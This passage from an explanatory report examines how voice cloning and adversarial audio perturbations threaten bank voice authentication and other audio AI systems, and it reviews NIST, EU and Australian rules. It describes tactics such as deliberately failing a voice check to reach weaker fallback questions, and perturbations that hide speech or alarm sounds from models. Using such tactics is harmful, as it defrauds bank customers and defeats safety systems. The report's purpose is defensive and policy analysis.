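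Santander and Halifax both argued that voice ID is more secure than asking customers for information they know. This is a reasonable defence, because the questions may be even weaker than a weak voice check. It is less convincing if the old method is still available, because an attacker who knows the answers can fail the voice check on purpose. Kamel and colleagues note that banks typically fall back on PINs, security questions or a member of staff when a voice check rejects genuine customers, for example because of a cold or a bad line.

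Adding a countermeasure would help but could annoy many customers. Goldstein and Sattar (2026), in *The voice fraud threat to banking*, cite data suggesting that about one banking call in 750 is potentially fraudulent. On a line with 11,000 calls a day, that would be about 15. At the 0.83% error rate that Hong and colleagues' countermeasure achieved under the best conditions, it would wrongly flag about 91 honest callers a day. Even if all 15 suspicious calls used clones and the countermeasure caught every one, only about one flagged call in seven would be fraudulent. At its error rate of about 25% on unfamiliar synthesisers, it would flag more than 2,700 honest callers a day. A bank could set the threshold to flag fewer people, but the countermeasure would then miss more clones.

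Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection, report that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, but they don't give the starting number. They also concede that many institutions still see voice deepfakes as "an emerging rather than fully operational threat", and they don't name a case in which a criminal used a cloned voice to pass a bank's automatic check. Because they have a reason to make the threat look large, their concession is more persuasive than the growth figure.

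Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes voice models, went much further, saying at an event with the Federal Reserve that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints as a way of identifying customers (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*). Given the laboratory results and the journalists' tests, this seems right about a voiceprint used alone with no countermeasure, but it is too strong for a bank that also checks the caller's phone and how unusual the transaction is. The article's real-life example is the $25 million Hong Kong transfer, in which the criminals deceived an employee rather than a voiceprint system.

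### Would anyone recognise a perturbation?

Neither the frauds in the table nor the journalists' tests needed an adversarial perturbation. Voice clones are cheap and can be made without access to the bank's model, so criminals have little reason to learn how to optimise perturbations.

A lack of confirmed crimes would therefore be good evidence that criminals have easier methods, but much weaker evidence that perturbations don't work or that nobody uses them, because most victims wouldn't recognise one. If a perturbation made a moderation system return an empty transcript, the platform would see the same result as for a recording without speech. If a burglar used one to hide the sound of breaking glass from an alarm, the alarm company might blame the microphone. To identify the attack, an investigator would need the original recording, the exact version of the model and a reason to check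 how the model had processed the recording.

The chance of a crime becoming public makes a large difference here. If each attack has a probability $r$ of someone recognising and reporting it, the probability that $n$ independent attacks all stay unknown is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If $r$ is 1%, which is only a guess, a hundred attacks would leave no public trace 37% of the time. If $r$ is 50%, which might be closer for a theft of millions from a bank, ten attacks would leave no public trace only about 0.1% of the time. A lack of public reports would therefore be stronger evidence against large bank thefts than against attacks on content moderation or alarms.

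Organisations would also need people who can recognise adversarial audio. According to the Biometric Update article on banks' defences, 60% of financial institutions in one survey had no dedicated response plan with forensic tools for investigating fraud by AI agents. Such fraud is a different kind of attack, but an institution without these tools is unlikely to be checking audio for adversarial perturbations.

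### What the rules require

The clearest official position on voice comes from the United States. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published in July 2025 to replace the 2017 edition, sets the current rules for proving one's identity to US government services online. Its one sentence on voice reads: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used."

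NIST allows other biometrics, such as faces and fingerprints, only together with a physical authenticator the person has, such as a device that holds a secret key. The system must wrongly match no more than one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, and people must always have an alternative that doesn't use biometrics. Tests should also show that fakes presented to the sensor succeed less than 7% of the time.

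Voice would have trouble meeting the last of these conditions. Hong and colleagues' results imply that, even with a countermeasure, about 20% of the best clones would get through if they came from unfamiliar programs, compared with under 1% from familiar ones. Only the lower rate would satisfy NIST's test, but the higher one matters more because criminals choose the program.

Limiting the number of attempts wouldn't solve the problem. NIST lets a person fail a biometric check up to five times in a row before a delay begins. If a clone had a 20% chance on each attempt and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed with probability

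$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

Five attempts with the same clone are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower. But an attacker could make a different clone for each attempt.

Temoshok and colleagues state that organisations outside government may use NIST's guidelines "on a voluntary basis", so an American bank can keep its voice check despite NIST's rule. Other governments disagree with NIST. The Australian tax office's *Voice authentication* calls the method "both a reliable and secure way" for callers to confirm their identity. The office enrols callers by having them say "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. A cloning program can produce that sentence in a caller's voice, so the security depends on the office's countermeasures and on whatever else it asks callers for.

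Kamel and colleagues report that European bank regulators have also questioned whether voice alone can count as "strong customer authentication" under EU payment rules, because it is susceptible to spoofing. Those rules require at least two elements of different kinds, drawn from something the customer knows, something the customer has and something the customer is. A voice is only one element, however hard it is to fake. A ban on relying on voice alone doesn't settle the more difficult question of whether voice should still count as one of the two when a clone costs so little. In the BBC's test, Santander recognised the phone as well as the voice, so requiring two elements might not have changed the result.

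The EU's AI Act deals with adversarial risk more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and secure, including against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. This would cover perturbations as well as clones, whereas NIST's rule on voice covers only identity checks. But Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness without setting a figure like NIST's 7%, so companies could meet it with very different tests, perhaps including some that leave out adaptive attacks.

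The requirement also doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* included uses "involving biometrics" and those in critical infrastructure in the December 2027 group. The rules for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws start in August 2028.

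The phrase "involving biometrics" doesn't make clear whether the rules cover a bank's voice check. Lawmakers have a reason to treat voice checks more leniently, because confirming a caller's claimed identity is less intrusive than picking a stranger out of a crowd. If they leave voice checks out of the high-risk category, Article 15 won't apply to them. That would make sense for privacy reasons, but it would exempt one of the audio systems that criminals have the strongest reason to attack.

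The May agreement also set 2 December 2026 as the date for companies to start watermarking AI-generated content, which could make some voice clones easier to detect. Goldstein and Sattar suggest that banks could treat a missing watermark as a warning sign, but that can't work for ordinary calls, because a real customer's voice has no watermark either. A watermark would expose a criminal who used a commercial service that added one, unless the criminal removed it. However, the cloning programs that Hong and colleagues tested are free, and a criminal can run them without a watermark.
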